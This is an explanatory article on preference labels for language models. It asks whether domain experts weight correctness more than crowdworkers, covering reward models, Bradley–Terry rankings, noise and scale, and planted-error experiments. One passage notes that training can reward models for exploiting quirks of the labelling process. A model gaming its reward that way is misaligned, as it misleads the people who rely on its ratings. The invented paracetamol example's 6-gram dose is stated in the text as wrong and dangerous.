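# Do expert annotators weight correctness more than crowdworkers do?

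## Preference labels and the people who give them

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater judged better overall. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect these labels in bulk to train models toward the kind of answer people choose and to rank finished models. Most raters have no professional training in the subject of the answers they compare.

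People can choose an answer because it is right or because it reads well, and the label is the same either way. This raises the question of whether domain experts give more weight to correctness than lay raters do. If they do, a second question is whether the gap between the two groups' choices measures how much the crowd's labels reflect style.

### One comparison, from prompt to label

In an invented example, someone asks how much paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) a healthy adult may take in a day. Answer A is a single plain sentence that gives the limit as 4 grams in 24 hours, or eight 500 mg tablets, with at least four hours between doses. Answer B opens with a friendly line, puts the dose in bold under a heading, adds neat bullet points, and gives the limit as 6 grams. That figure is wrong, and a person who followed it could damage their liver.

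The same pair could also appear on Arena, a public website that started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. As Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Chatbot Arena*, the site picks two models and hides their names. The user types any question, reads the two answers side by side and votes for one of them, or chooses "tie" or "both are bad". A user who cannot decide can keep chatting until one model seems better. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. If the user prefers B, the database records the conversation, the two model names and a win for the model behind B, but not the reason for the vote. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, complain that most preference data consist of binary marks, which don't show what the rater liked.

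### Correctness, style and completeness

Correctness is whether what the answer says is true, or its code works, by a standard that doesn't depend on what the rater likes. For the paracetamol pair, that standard is the dosing guidance, which A meets. Style covers the features that can change while the content stays the same, such as formatting, tone, fluency, confidence and wordiness. Removing the greeting, heading and bullets from B would leave its content unchanged, including the wrong figure.

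Completeness is how much of the relevant content an answer covers. Many cold and flu remedies also contain paracetamol, which counts toward the daily limit. An answer that mentioned this would be more complete than A and especially useful to a reader with a cold.

Length reflects both style and completeness. Adding the warning about cold remedies to A would lengthen it by a dozen or so words, all of them useful information. A remark that one should always be careful with medicines would add about as many words but tell the reader nothing new. Many studies have only a word count, which treats these additions alike, so evidence that raters like longer answers does not yet show that they are choosing on style. Li and colleagues separated length from content by breaking answers down into 29 properties. "Lengthy" is a word count, "contain rich info" is a separate rating, and three other properties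 cover errors, graded by severity.

### Training on labels

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, a ranking of nine contains 36. From these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number r. Training reduces this quantity, averaged over the pairs:

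loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the rejected one's, so the reward model learns to predict the contractors' choices. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher.

The reward therefore reflects whatever influenced the raters' choices. If they often chose answers like B, headings and bullets would raise an answer's score, and confident wrong numbers would lower it less than they should. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on the method, warned that training rewards models for exploiting quirks of the labelling process, and that a test with the same raters would not reveal this because the same quirks would affect the test.

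How much correctness counts in a label also depends partly on the instructions employers give annotators. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

### Ranking on labels

A leaderboard has to turn millions of votes into one score per model. The share of battles won will not do, because a model that met weak opponents would look strong, a flaw that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every competitor a strength and lets the chance of a win depend only on the difference between two strengths, a and b:

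P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

This is the same curve as in the reward model, applied to whole language models instead of single answers. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. It can compare two models that were never matched directly, provided a chain of other matches connects them.

Elo ratings, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess, are a close relative. With ratings A and B, the usual formula is:

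P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A 100-point lead gives a model about a 64% chance of winning, and a 200-point lead about 76%. Conversely, if one model wins 64 of 100 votes against another, the fitted gap is about 100 points. The practical difference is that Elo's system adjusts ratings after each game, while a Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes at once. Chatbot Arena began with Elo and switched because, according to Chiang and colleagues, Bradley–Terry scores are better for statistical estimation. Many people still call them Elo scores.

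The gaps at the top are small. In Arena's text ranking for early October 2026, as reported in ITHome's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), the first model scored 1525 and the tenth 1494. By the formula, a 31-point lead is a win rate of about 54%. Fewer than five voters in a hundred would have to change sides to bring the two level, and a well-placed heading could plausibly sway that many. ITHome cautions that the scores reflect users' subjective preference and are not an absolute test of ability. In 2026, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026), Arena added a factuality measure that extracts checkable claims from the answers and verifies them. Arena has also published rankings that adjust for style, but its voters still judge each answer as a whole.

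### Who the raters are

A crowdworker is a rater recruited from a general pool, with no required expertise in the subject of the answer. The pool is usually an online labour market such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where requesters post small paid tasks and workers choose among them. Requesters can require workers to pass a short qualifying test or have a record of accepted work.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written responses from crowds. These researchers most often wanted to evaluate model output, and they used Prolific and Mechanical Turk more than other platforms. Of the 100, 44 reported seeing responses that workers had produced with a language model. This figure is for free text and does not carry over directly to clicks between two answers. But a worker who pastes both answers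 into a chatbot and copies its verdict has not given a layperson's preference, and this is harder to detect from a click than from written text.

Other crowds fit the definition less neatly. Arena's voters are unpaid and ask their own questions, and Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. Some must know a lot about what they ask, but the site does not require expertise, so their votes count as crowd votes here. OpenAI's contractors had to pass a screening test, but it was meant to find people sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful output, not people with expertise in a subject such as pharmacy.

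A domain expert is a rater with professional training in the subject of the answer, such as a pharmacist or physician for the paracetamol question. Neither a degree alone nor years of annotation work qualifies someone. Published studies use "expert" much more loosely, for anyone from a master's graduate to a board-certified physician. Chiang and colleagues, for example, compared their crowd with "experts" who were graduate students at Berkeley. The students were asked to look up the facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each pair. Such raters may differ from the crowd more in the time they spend and the instructions they receive than in what they know.

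### Why an expert and a lay rater may differ

Suppose a pharmacist chooses A and a lay rater chooses B. They may differ in detection, meaning that the lay rater did not notice the error. Even a rater who cares deeply about the truth will find 6 grams as plausible as 4 if they do not know the limit.

But perhaps he had read the packet that morning, noticed that B's figure was too high, and chose B anyway because it was friendlier and better laid out. In that case, he and the pharmacist differ in their weight on correctness, meaning how much a difference in correctness affects their choice once they notice it, compared with other differences.

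Or he was careless. He had forty more pairs to get through, and clicked on the answer that filled more of the screen.

Annotators may choose a less accurate response because they give correctness less weight, miss the error, or are careless, and the recorded label is the same in each case. A gap between experts' and crowdworkers' labels therefore doesn't by itself show that experts care more about correctness. Differences in detection or carelessness can produce just as large a gap between two groups that value correctness equally. Chiang and colleagues found that their crowd users agreed with graduate students somewhat less often than the students agreed with each other, and attributed most of the difference to crowd users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. If so, the gap has little to do with how much weight each group gives correctness.

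Some disagreement would remain even if everyone were careful and well informed. OpenAI's contractors, who worked under common instructions, agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* notes that many pairs have no unambiguous right answer, especially when the two texts are similar. Two panels of pharmacists would also differ on some pairs, so part of any gap between experts and crowdworkers would not be due to expertise.

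### What more raters can fix

For a long time, the standard reply to doubts about crowdworkers was to hire more of them. That reply rests largely on *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, in which Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) collected ten labels per item from Mechanical Turk workers on five language tasks and compared them with expert labels. In the task they studied most closely, workers rated the emotions in news headlines. A single expert agreed with the other experts better than a single worker did, but the average of four workers was generally as good as one expert. For fear, even ten workers fell slightly short. In another task, workers identified which sense of "president" a passage used. The majority matched the reference label in 176 of 177 cases, and in the remaining case the reference was wrong.

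These tasks have a fixed set of responses, and any fluent reader can answer them. The workers' errors were mostly scattered, so they cancel when answers are pooled. If nine raters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. Pooling therefore deals well with carelessness. Now suppose the wrong answer looks better to people who don't know the subject, such as raters who have never heard of the 4-gram limit, and each rater is right only 40% of the time. The majority of nine is then right about 27% of the time, which is worse than one rater alone, so pooling these raters can't replace asking an expert such as a pharmacist.

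Snow and colleagues also used a small set of expert labels to estimate each worker's error pattern, then weighted the workers' votes accordingly instead of counting them equally. This raised accuracy by about four percentage points on one task and a little over three on another. The method requires trustworthy expert labels, so the finding does not justify doing without experts on medical or legal answers.

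### Why the answer matters

Crowd votes have become a standard that companies pay for. By August 2026, Arena's text ranking alone used more than 7.9 million votes, according to Mehr News. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that every major laboratory uses the leaderboard and that the company's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

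Anyone who trains or buys a model based on these votes needs to know why raters disagree with experts, because the remedy depends on the cause. Raters who miss errors need a reference answer or time to look things up. If they notice the errors but don't care about them, a reference answer will do little, and the buyer has to change the instructions or the raters. If they click carelessly, the remedy is to add attention checks and collect more votes per pair.

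The rate at which experts and crowdworkers disagree does not measure the style share, which is the part of a set of preference labels that is due to style. Suppose the two groups disagree on 20 pairs in 100. Some of those disagreements may come from errors the crowdworkers didn't notice, or from pairs on which experts disagree among themselves. On some of the other 80 pairs, the crowdworkers may have picked the correct answer because of its bullet points.

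## What expert–crowd disagreement can and cannot measure

A single formula can describe a rater who misses an error, one who cares more about layout, and one who clicks carelessly. It also helps show which measurements would distinguish them.

### A model of one choice

Let C be the difference in correctness that a rater notices between answers A and B. It is positive if A looks more correct to the rater and zero if the rater sees no difference. S is the difference in style and K the difference in completeness, again positive when A is ahead. The rater gives these differences the weights c, s and k, and the sum is the rater's lean toward A:

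lean = c·C + s·S + k·K

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−lean/n))

This is the Bradley–Terry curve with the gap in strength broken into parts. The new quantity n is the rater's noise, which covers everything else that affects the click, such as tiredness or a slip of the mouse. When n is small, even a slight preference decides the choice, but as n grows, the choice gets closer to a coin toss.

For the paracetamol pair, where A is correct and B looks better, take C = 1, S = −1 and K = 0. Suppose a pharmacist has a correctness weight of 2, a style weight of 1 and noise of 1. (A real pharmacist would presumably put far more weight on a dangerous dose, but small numbers keep the arithmetic easy.) Her lean is 2 − 1 = 1, so she prefers A 73% of the time. A lay rater with the same weights who misses the error has C = 0 and a lean of −1, so he prefers A 27% of the time. Another lay rater notices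 the error but has a correctness weight of 1 and a style weight of 2, which gives him the same lean of −1 and the same 27% preference for A.

A careless rater with the pharmacist's weights and twice her noise prefers A 62% of the time. More noise would bring that figure closer to 50% but never below it. So if a group picks the wrong answer well over half the time on a certain kind of pair, carelessness alone can't explain it.

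When researchers fit the formula to a whole group, n also reflects lasting differences in taste between its members. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives the same curve from annotators who are perfectly consistent. Each has a fixed bias, and the randomness comes from which annotator gets the pair. The derivation assumes that everyone's biases follow the same bell-shaped distribution, the Gumbel, with the same spread. A group that looks noisy may therefore consist of careful people who want different things. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that researchers can't recover this mix of preferences from pairwise labels and would need rankings of at least three answers.

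### Why the weights have no fixed scale

The formula depends only on the ratio of each weight to the noise. If a rater's weights and noise all double, every probability stays the same. Fitting the formula to labels can therefore estimate only c/n, s/n and k/n.

Suppose a choice model fitted separately to each group's preferences gives coefficients of 2 for correctness and 1 for style among experts, and 1 and 0.5 among crowdworkers. The two groups may have the same underlying weights, with the crowdworkers' choices being twice as noisy. That is a simpler explanation than experts caring twice as much about both correctness and style.

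These experts choose the more correct answer in 73% of conflict pairs, where the more correct answer has the less appealing style, and the crowd does so in 62%. In aligned pairs, where one answer is better in both correctness and style, the figures are 95% and 82%. The crowd makes more mistakes on both kinds of pair, but both groups give correctness twice as much weight as style. The ratio of these weights, c/s, is the quantity to compare between groups because the noise cancels out of it.

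*Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Allison, 1999) illustrates the same problem in sociology, using the careers of 301 male and 177 female biochemists. In a standard analysis, each additional published article raised a man's odds of promotion by about 8% and a woman's by about 4%. This could mean that women were rewarded less for the same work, but the women's coefficients were smaller on every other factor too, which would also be expected if unmeasured circumstances mattered more in women's careers. Once Allison allowed the amount of unmeasured variation to differ between the sexes, he could no longer reject the hypothesis that the underlying weights were equal (p = 0.13).

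Allison's remedy is to assume that at least one weight is the same in both groups. If experts and crowdworkers cared equally about completeness, a completeness coefficient half as large in the crowd would mean twice the noise, and researchers could rescale the other coefficients to match. Researchers can't test this assumption with the labels, so they have to justify it on other grounds. Noise can't reverse a coefficient's sign, however, so if experts avoided heavy formatting and the crowd sought it out, the two groups' tastes would have to differ.

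The same question comes up in market research, where *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* discusses the claim that much of the apparent variety in what consumers value is a scale effect, with some people choosing more randomly than others. For annotators, *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes Bradley–Terry variants that give each person their own multiplier, equivalent to 1/n. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), a set of mental-health questions with clinician-rated answers, gives each clinician such a multiplier and a personal offset. It treats most of the variation between clinicians as legitimate, since some are stricter than others. A multiplier fits strictness and carelessness equally well, so its size does not show which one is present.

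Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, agree with Allison's mathematics but argue that the problem matters only to someone interested in the hidden quantity behind the choice. A company that wants to know how often crowdworkers pick the wrong answer can compare percentages and ignore n. This seems right, but how much people care about correctness is a question about the hidden quantity. Kuha and Mills accept that this quantity can be the real subject, for example in choices between products, where it is the difference in usefulness to the buyer. In such cases they advise measuring it better. For preference labels, that could mean asking annotators how much better one answer is, or showing them the same pair twice.

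### What the ratio misses

The ratio accounts for noise but not for missed errors. In the formula, C is the difference in correctness that the rater notices, but a researcher usually has only an answer key and enters the true difference. Suppose crowdworkers have the same weights and noise as the experts above but miss half of the errors. They then choose the more correct answer in 50% of conflict pairs and 84% of aligned pairs. Fitting the formula to these figures gives equal weights for correctness and style, even though the crowd actually gives correctness twice the weight of style. A crowd that noticed every error and weighted the two equally could produce the same percentages.

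The ratio is also valid only if noise affects all choices equally. This fails for a rater who reads half the pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. If he applied the experts' weights to the pairs he read, his fitted ratio would be about 2.9 instead of 2, and he would seem to weight correctness more than they do.

### Policy capturing and the lens model

The idea of recovering people's weights from their choices is much older than language models and goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. Brunswik thought that people use several cues, none of them fully reliable, to infer things they cannot observe directly. For example, a person might predict the weather from the day's temperature and rainfall (Brunswik Society, 2025). In his lens model, the cues sit like a lens between the environment and the person. Each cue is related more or less closely to the truth, and the person relies on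 each one more or less heavily.

Brunswik's student Kenneth Hammond brought the model to professional judgment in 1955. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes one of the studies he drew on, in which ten clinicians estimated the IQs of 78 patients from inkblot tests. The researchers fitted a weighted sum of four cues to each clinician's estimates. Formulas fitted on 39 of the patients predicted the clinicians' estimates for the other 39 well, with a median correlation of 0.85. They also showed that some clinicians relied on cues unrelated to IQ and others neglected useful ones.

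Researchers call this method policy capturing or judgment analysis. A "policy" is a person's consistent way of weighting cues. For preference labels, the cues are correctness, style and completeness, and the judgment is the label. An answer key describes the environment. Dhami and Ayton's study of bail decisions, which Dhami and Mumpower also describe, could serve as a template. They gave 81 British judges 41 invented cases that varied on nine cues, such as the seriousness of the offence. Seven of the cases were repeats, to measure how often a judge decided the same case differently. The researchers held back another seven to test the fitted policies.

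In this tradition, agreement between two people has a simple approximate formula, which Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, set out:

agreement ≈ G × R₁ × R₂

Agreement is the correlation between two people's judgments of the same cases. G measures how similar their policies are, and each person's R measures how closely their judgments follow their own policy. Doherty and colleagues report a study in which 16 insurance managers judged job applicants, with R values between 0.45 and 0.70. If the managers at the two ends of that range had shared the same policy (G = 1), their judgments would have correlated at only about 0.32. A low R can come from carelessness or from cues that the researchers left out, and the repeated cases help to separate the two.

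Dhami and Olsson (2008), in *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm*, use the term "false disagreement" for cases where people share a policy but reach different judgments because they apply it inconsistently. In Berndt Brehmer's experiments, pairs of people who had learned conflicting policies judged a series of cases together. Their policies grew more alike, but they kept disagreeing because each person applied their policy less consistently while changing it. "False agreement" occurs when people with different policies reach the same judgment, which Dhami and Mumpower note happens when the cues are strongly correlated. For instance, in an aligned pair, where the same answer is better on both facts and headings, a rater who cares only about facts and a rater who cares only about headings choose the same answer.

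In these studies, experts did not reliably weight cues better than novices. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 259 judgment tasks and nearly 320,000 judgments. They adjusted for how predictable the tasks were and found that experts applied their weights more consistently than novices, but that those weights did not match the cues' actual predictive value any better. In one exception, Hammond's group reanalysed another study of IQ estimates from inkblot tests and found that the more sophisticated clinicians weighted the cues better than the naive ones but were no more consistent.

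These results are a reason not to assume that pharmacists and laypeople weight correctness differently, but they don't establish that the two groups weight it alike. In many of these tasks, the experimenter gave people the values of the cues, so they didn't have to detect anything themselves, and finding the error may be most of what a pharmacist contributes.

Raters may not choose according to what they say they care about, so asking them directly, though quicker, could mislead. In a study of professors' salaries that Doherty and colleagues describe, 40 faculty members assigned salaries to profiles and also stated how much weight they gave each factor. For all 40, the weights fitted to their decisions predicted further decisions better than their stated weights did. People have some insight, since 7 of 11 accounting students picked out the weights fitted to their own decisions from a list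 of 40 sets. Still, a crowdworker who sincerely ranks accuracy first on a questionnaire may not put it first when comparing answers.

### Defining the style share

The style share can mean at least three things, depending on what counts as "due to" style.

The weight annotators give to correctness can be measured by the share of labels in which the less correct answer won because it looked better. This measure suits someone who trains a model on the labels and worries about rewarding wrong answers. It counts these labels whether or not the rater noticed the error.

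It can also mean the share of labels that would flip if both answers had the same style. That is closer to what a company needs to know when deciding whether to strip formatting before raters see the answers. Some labels would flip from right to wrong. If a rater missed an error but chose the correct answer for its neat bullet points, removing the bullets would leave the rater to guess. Raters also change some labels when they see the same pair again with its style unchanged, so researchers have to subtract that rate.

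The weight of style can also mean its share of the variation in choices that a fitted model explains. This share is easy to compute from votes but is the hardest measure to interpret, because it depends on how often the response with the better style is also the more correct one in the pairs collected. If it nearly always is, there is no unique way to divide the explained variation between style and correctness.

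### Four crowds, one disagreement rate

In a hypothetical set of 200 pairs, 100 are conflict pairs and 100 are aligned. In every pair, one answer is more correct, and the two are equally complete. The more correct answer is on the left half the time. Experts and crowdworkers disagree on 40 pairs, or 20%. Here are four ways this could happen.

1. The crowd sees every error but follows style in 40 conflict pairs. Experts are always right.
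2. The crowd misses the error in 40 conflict pairs, and style decides those labels. Experts are always right.
3. The crowd ignores style. It detects the better answer in 60% of all pairs, which is 120, and guesses on the other 80, getting half of them wrong. Experts are always right.
4. The crowd follows style in 70 conflict pairs, and experts follow it in 30 of the same ones.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
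|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert–crowd disagreement, all pairs | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Disagreement on conflict pairs | 40% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Disagreement on aligned pairs | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Crowd labels that are wrong | 20% | 20% | 20% | 35% |
| Expert labels that are wrong | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Style overturned correctness (crowd) | 20% | 20% | 0% | 35% |
| Would flip with style equalised (crowd) | 20% | 10% or more | 0% | 17.5% or more |
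| Style's share of explained variation (crowd) | 31% | 31% | 0% | 84% |

The same 20% disagreement can occur with a style share of zero or 84%. Even within a single case, the share depends on how it is defined. In case 1, style overturned correctness in 20% of the labels but accounts for 31% of the explained variation. The 31% comes from correlating the crowd's choices with each cue. The crowd chose the correct answer in 160 pairs and rejected it in 40, a correlation of (160 − 40)/200 = 0.6. It chose the more stylish answer in 140 pairs and rejected it in 60, a correlation of 0.4. Because there are equal numbers of conflict and aligned pairs, the two cues are uncorrelated, and the explained variation is the sum of the squared correlations, 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. Style contributes 0.16 of this, or 31%. In case 4, the correlations are 0.3 for correctness and 0.7 for style, so style contributes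 84%.

The figure for flipped labels in case 2 is a minimum. If style were equalised, the crowd would have to guess in the 40 pairs where it missed the error, and about 20 labels would change. But people who miss errors in conflict pairs probably miss them in aligned pairs too. There they choose the right answer because of its style, so their labels match the experts' and these misses don't affect the disagreement rate. If the crowd missed another 40 errors this way, equalising style would change about 20 more labels, and the share of flipped labels would rise from 10% to 20%.

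The style share, meaning the share of labels in which style overturns correctness, also depends on the mix of pairs. Suppose the case 1 crowd, which follows style in 40% of conflict pairs, labels 20 conflict pairs and 180 aligned ones instead. Style would then overturn correctness in 8 of 200 labels, or 4%, even though the crowd's preferences were the same. A style share from one collection of pairs is therefore weak evidence about another collection unless both have a similar proportion of conflict pairs.

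### Telling the cases apart

Identifying case 3, where the crowd guesses, requires comparing disagreement on conflict pairs with disagreement on aligned pairs. A crowd that guesses is wrong equally often on both, while a crowd that follows style is wrong only on conflict pairs. The comparison requires an independent judgment of which answer is more correct and which is more appealing. It also shows whether more raters would help. Pooling their ratings would cancel most of the wrong guesses in case 3, if different people guess on different pairs, but it would not cancel a shared lean toward style in cases 1 and 2.

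Cases 1 and 2 produce identical labels, so analyzing the labels can't separate them, but telling raters about the error and asking again can. In the paracetamol pair, researchers could add a note beside B that 6 grams is above the daily limit. The case 1 crowd already knew that, so its 40 labels would stay the same. In case 2 the note would be new information, and all 40 labels would change if the crowd gives correctness the same weight as the experts do. If 30 of the 40 changed, missed errors would account for three-quarters of the disagreement. The note would probably also help the guessers in case 3 if they guessed because they didn't know the answer, rather than because they weren't reading.

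However, raters can infer from such a note what the researcher considers important, and some will change their labels to oblige. The number of changed labels may therefore overstate how many errors raters had missed, and raters may weight correctness more than they would in ordinary use. A partial check is to give other raters a note about something trivial, such as a difference in punctuation, and count how many change their labels.

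Neither step is enough for case 4, where the experts follow style too. Its disagreement figures match case 1's, with 40% on conflict pairs and none on aligned ones. A researcher who treated the expert labels as correct would conclude that style made 20% of the crowd's labels wrong, but the real figure is 35%. Researchers therefore have to check the expert labels against the answer key too. Disagreement also depends on whether the two groups make mistakes on the same pairs. If the experts had instead followed style in the 30 conflict pairs where the crowd didn't, the two groups would have disagreed on all 100 conflict pairs, or 50% of the total, though each group would have made as many mistakes as before.

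Dhami and Mumpower note that researchers used expert judgments in some policy-capturing studies that had no outcome to compare judgments with. Doing this with preference labels would hide any preference for style that experts share with crowdworkers. Researchers can still measure that preference by writing each answer in two styles, with the same content, and choosing at random which version to show. If an expert's choice changes more often when the styles change than when the same pair is repeated, style affects the expert's choices too.

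## Experiments with planted errors and added polish

Researchers who plant an error in an answer know which version is right without asking an expert. If they also add the polish, they know which version is more polished. They can then measure how much an error lowers each group's ratings, and compare that with how much a plainer or shorter presentation lowers them.

### Twelve versions of each answer

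Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, ran such an experiment with crowdworkers and a panel they called experts. They chose 40 general questions, such as how best to deal with stress, and left out mathematics, coding and creative writing so that any member of the public could judge the answers. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, wrote 12 answers to each question, six of about 100 words and six of about 50. In each set of six, one answer was correct, one had a single minor factual error, one had about three minor errors and one had about three major errors. The other two were factually correct, but one had the spelling slips of an advanced learner of English and the other had the grammatical mistakes of an intermediate learner. Wu and Aji read all the answers and edited those that lacked the intended mistakes.

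Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, and major errors included bad advice. For the question about stress, one answer with minor errors recommended ten hours of sleep and meditation with a professional named John Zen. An answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", which combines flute-playing and yoga.

Pairing every version of an answer with every other version, in both orders, gave 5,280 comparisons across the 40 questions. On Mechanical Turk, 377 American workers with long and nearly perfect work records judged all of them, choosing the better answer or calling a tie. Twenty experts judged 200 of the same pairs under the same instructions. The experts needed a master's degree from an English-speaking country to qualify, so they were well-educated generalists rather than domain experts.

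Wu and Aji turned each group's choices into Elo ratings for the 12 versions. The long correct answer's rating minus another version's rating shows how heavily the group penalized that version's fault. The Elo formula converts this difference into the chance that the long correct answer beats the other version, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Fault | Crowd: points lost | Crowd: correct answer wins | Experts: points lost | Experts: correct answer wins |
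|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 17 | 52% | 25 | 54% |
| About three minor factual errors | 59 | 58% | 138 | 69% |
| About three major factual errors | 66 | 59% | 270 | 83% |
| Half the length | 121 | 67% | 133 | 68% |
| Spelling mistakes | 50 | 57% | 24 | 53% |
| Grammatical mistakes | 76 | 61% | 54 | 58% |

Halving an answer's length lowered its ratings by about the same amount in both groups, but major factual errors lowered the experts' ratings by four times as many points as the crowd's. The drop for major errors was about 0.5 times the drop for halved length among the crowd and 2.0 times among the experts. Based on these ratings, the crowd would prefer a long answer full of major errors to a short correct one 58% of the time, and the experts would do so 31% of the time.

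### How firm the ratios are

Noise alone can't explain the difference between the groups, because it would shrink all the crowd's penalties by the same factor. The crowd's penalty for halving the length is 91% of the experts', but its penalty for major errors is only 24% of theirs.

These drops are measured from the long correct answer, and a different baseline changes them somewhat. Averaged over all six kinds of answer, halving the length lowered scores by 93 points with the crowd and 154 with the experts. Averaged over long and short answers, major errors lowered scores by 50 points with the crowd and 234 with the experts. The ratio of the error drop to the length drop stays at about 0.5 for the crowd and falls to about 1.5 for the experts, so the gap between the groups narrows but remains large.

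The grammar results are weaker evidence that crowdworkers care more about surface polish, because they differ with answer length. In long answers, grammatical mistakes lowered scores more among crowdworkers than among experts. In short answers, they lowered scores by 49 points among crowdworkers and 174 among experts.

Such swings are expected with so few expert judgments. Each version appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, against 880 of the crowd's. By a rough calculation, chance could easily produce gaps of 50 points or more between two versions in the experts' ratings. That is enough to explain the experts' penalties for spelling and grammar, but not their larger penalty for major errors. The small sample also makes all the experts' penalties look smaller than they should. Every version starts at 1,000 points and moves by at most 32 points per comparison, so after 33 comparisons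 the ratings had probably covered about four-fifths of the distance to the values they would settle at with more comparisons. This affects the ratio much less, because all the penalties shrink together.

### Whether the crowd noticed the errors

The crowd's low ratio may reflect missed errors rather than a low weight on correctness. This is likely because workers could submit a choice after 20 seconds, while reading two 100-word answers at an ordinary pace takes closer to 50. The experts spent about two minutes on each pair. Someone who skims can see which answer is longer and may notice some bad grammar, but will often miss a wrong number in the third sentence. Skimming would therefore greatly reduce the penalty for errors and leave the penalty for short answers almost unchanged, which is the pattern in the crowd's ratings.

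In a second round of the experiment, Wu and Aji asked raters to compare the answers separately on accuracy, helpfulness and language. If crowdworkers had noticed the errors and preferred longer answers anyway, their accuracy ratings should have reflected the errors. Among the short answers, the crowd's accuracy ratings were 963 for the correct version, 978 for the versions with one or several minor errors, and 955 for the version with major errors. Three major errors therefore lowered the accuracy rating by 8 points, compared with 33 points when the crowd judged the same short answers overall. Wu and Aji report that asking separately did not significantly improve the crowd's evaluations.

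The crowd's accuracy ratings followed length. Halving a correct answer lowered its accuracy rating by 93 points, while adding about three minor errors to the long version lowered it by 20. This looks like a halo effect, in which liking an answer overall raises a rater's scores on every criterion. Raters answered all three questions on one screen, which would make it easy to choose a favorite and click it three times. A few workers may therefore have noticed an error and still marked the answer as more accurate, but this is unlikely to explain most of the missing penalty. It is more likely that workers missed the errors, either because they rushed or because they didn't know the facts.

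The experts were also susceptible to the halo effect. When they rated accuracy alone, halving a correct answer lowered its score by 140 points, about as much as adding several minor errors did (136). Wu and Aji observe that the experts' accuracy ratings closely match their overall ratings, and conclude that the experts prioritized factual accuracy. The ratings could also match because how much the experts liked an answer overall influenced their accuracy ratings. Still, the experts clearly noticed many errors that the crowdworkers missed.

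The experts' advantage can hardly have come from specialist knowledge, since Wu and Aji chose questions that didn't require any. A reader can doubt the benefits of ten cups of coffee a day without specialist training, for example. Education may have helped with some of the facts, but the time the experts took probably explains much of the difference. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how careful reading differs from hasty reading than of how experts differ from laypeople.

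### Length as content

The lower scores for short answers don't reflect style alone either. An answer of 50 words has room for fewer suggestions than one of 100, so the shorter versions in this experiment were usually less complete. Wu and Aji note that the preference for longer answers was to be expected because the judging criteria included level of detail.

When asked only about helpfulness, the experts favored length much more than the crowd did. Halving a correct answer lowered its rating by 229 points with the experts and 62 with the crowd, so the longer answer would win 79% and 59% of the time, respectively. The experts probably found the additional advice useful, rather than being more easily impressed by extra words. The ratio of 2.0 therefore compares their response to errors with their response to a mixture of style and completeness, and their ratio of correctness to style alone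 could be higher.

The individual labels also fit poorly with the idea that experts judge mainly by correctness and crowdworkers by style. On the 200 pairs that both groups judged, Cohen's kappa was 0.08, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both groups had used the three options equally often, this would mean they chose the same label on about 39% of pairs, compared with 33% by chance. The experts' agreement with the language models that Wu and Aji used as additional judges was only slightly higher, with a kappa of 0.09 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude. Only one expert judged each pair, so the experiment couldn't measure how often experts agree with each other.

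Disagreement on single pairs is roughly 60%, but much of it probably comes from close calls, ties and inattention, so it would be a poor estimate of the style share. Averaging across many pairs cancels out much of this scatter and reveals a clear difference between the groups.

### Confident wording

Researchers can ask a model for the same kind of answer in a different tone, whereas shortening an answer removes information. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the tone in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* to see whether confident wording affects how well people spot errors.

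Their first experiment used answers without any added polish. Crowdworkers from Prolific checked 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, for ten types of error. Different crowdworkers rated the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality. A statistical model estimated how much each error type lowered the quality score. Refusing to answer a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source material had much smaller effects. The raters may have given these errors little weight, or they may not have noticed errors that others had marked.

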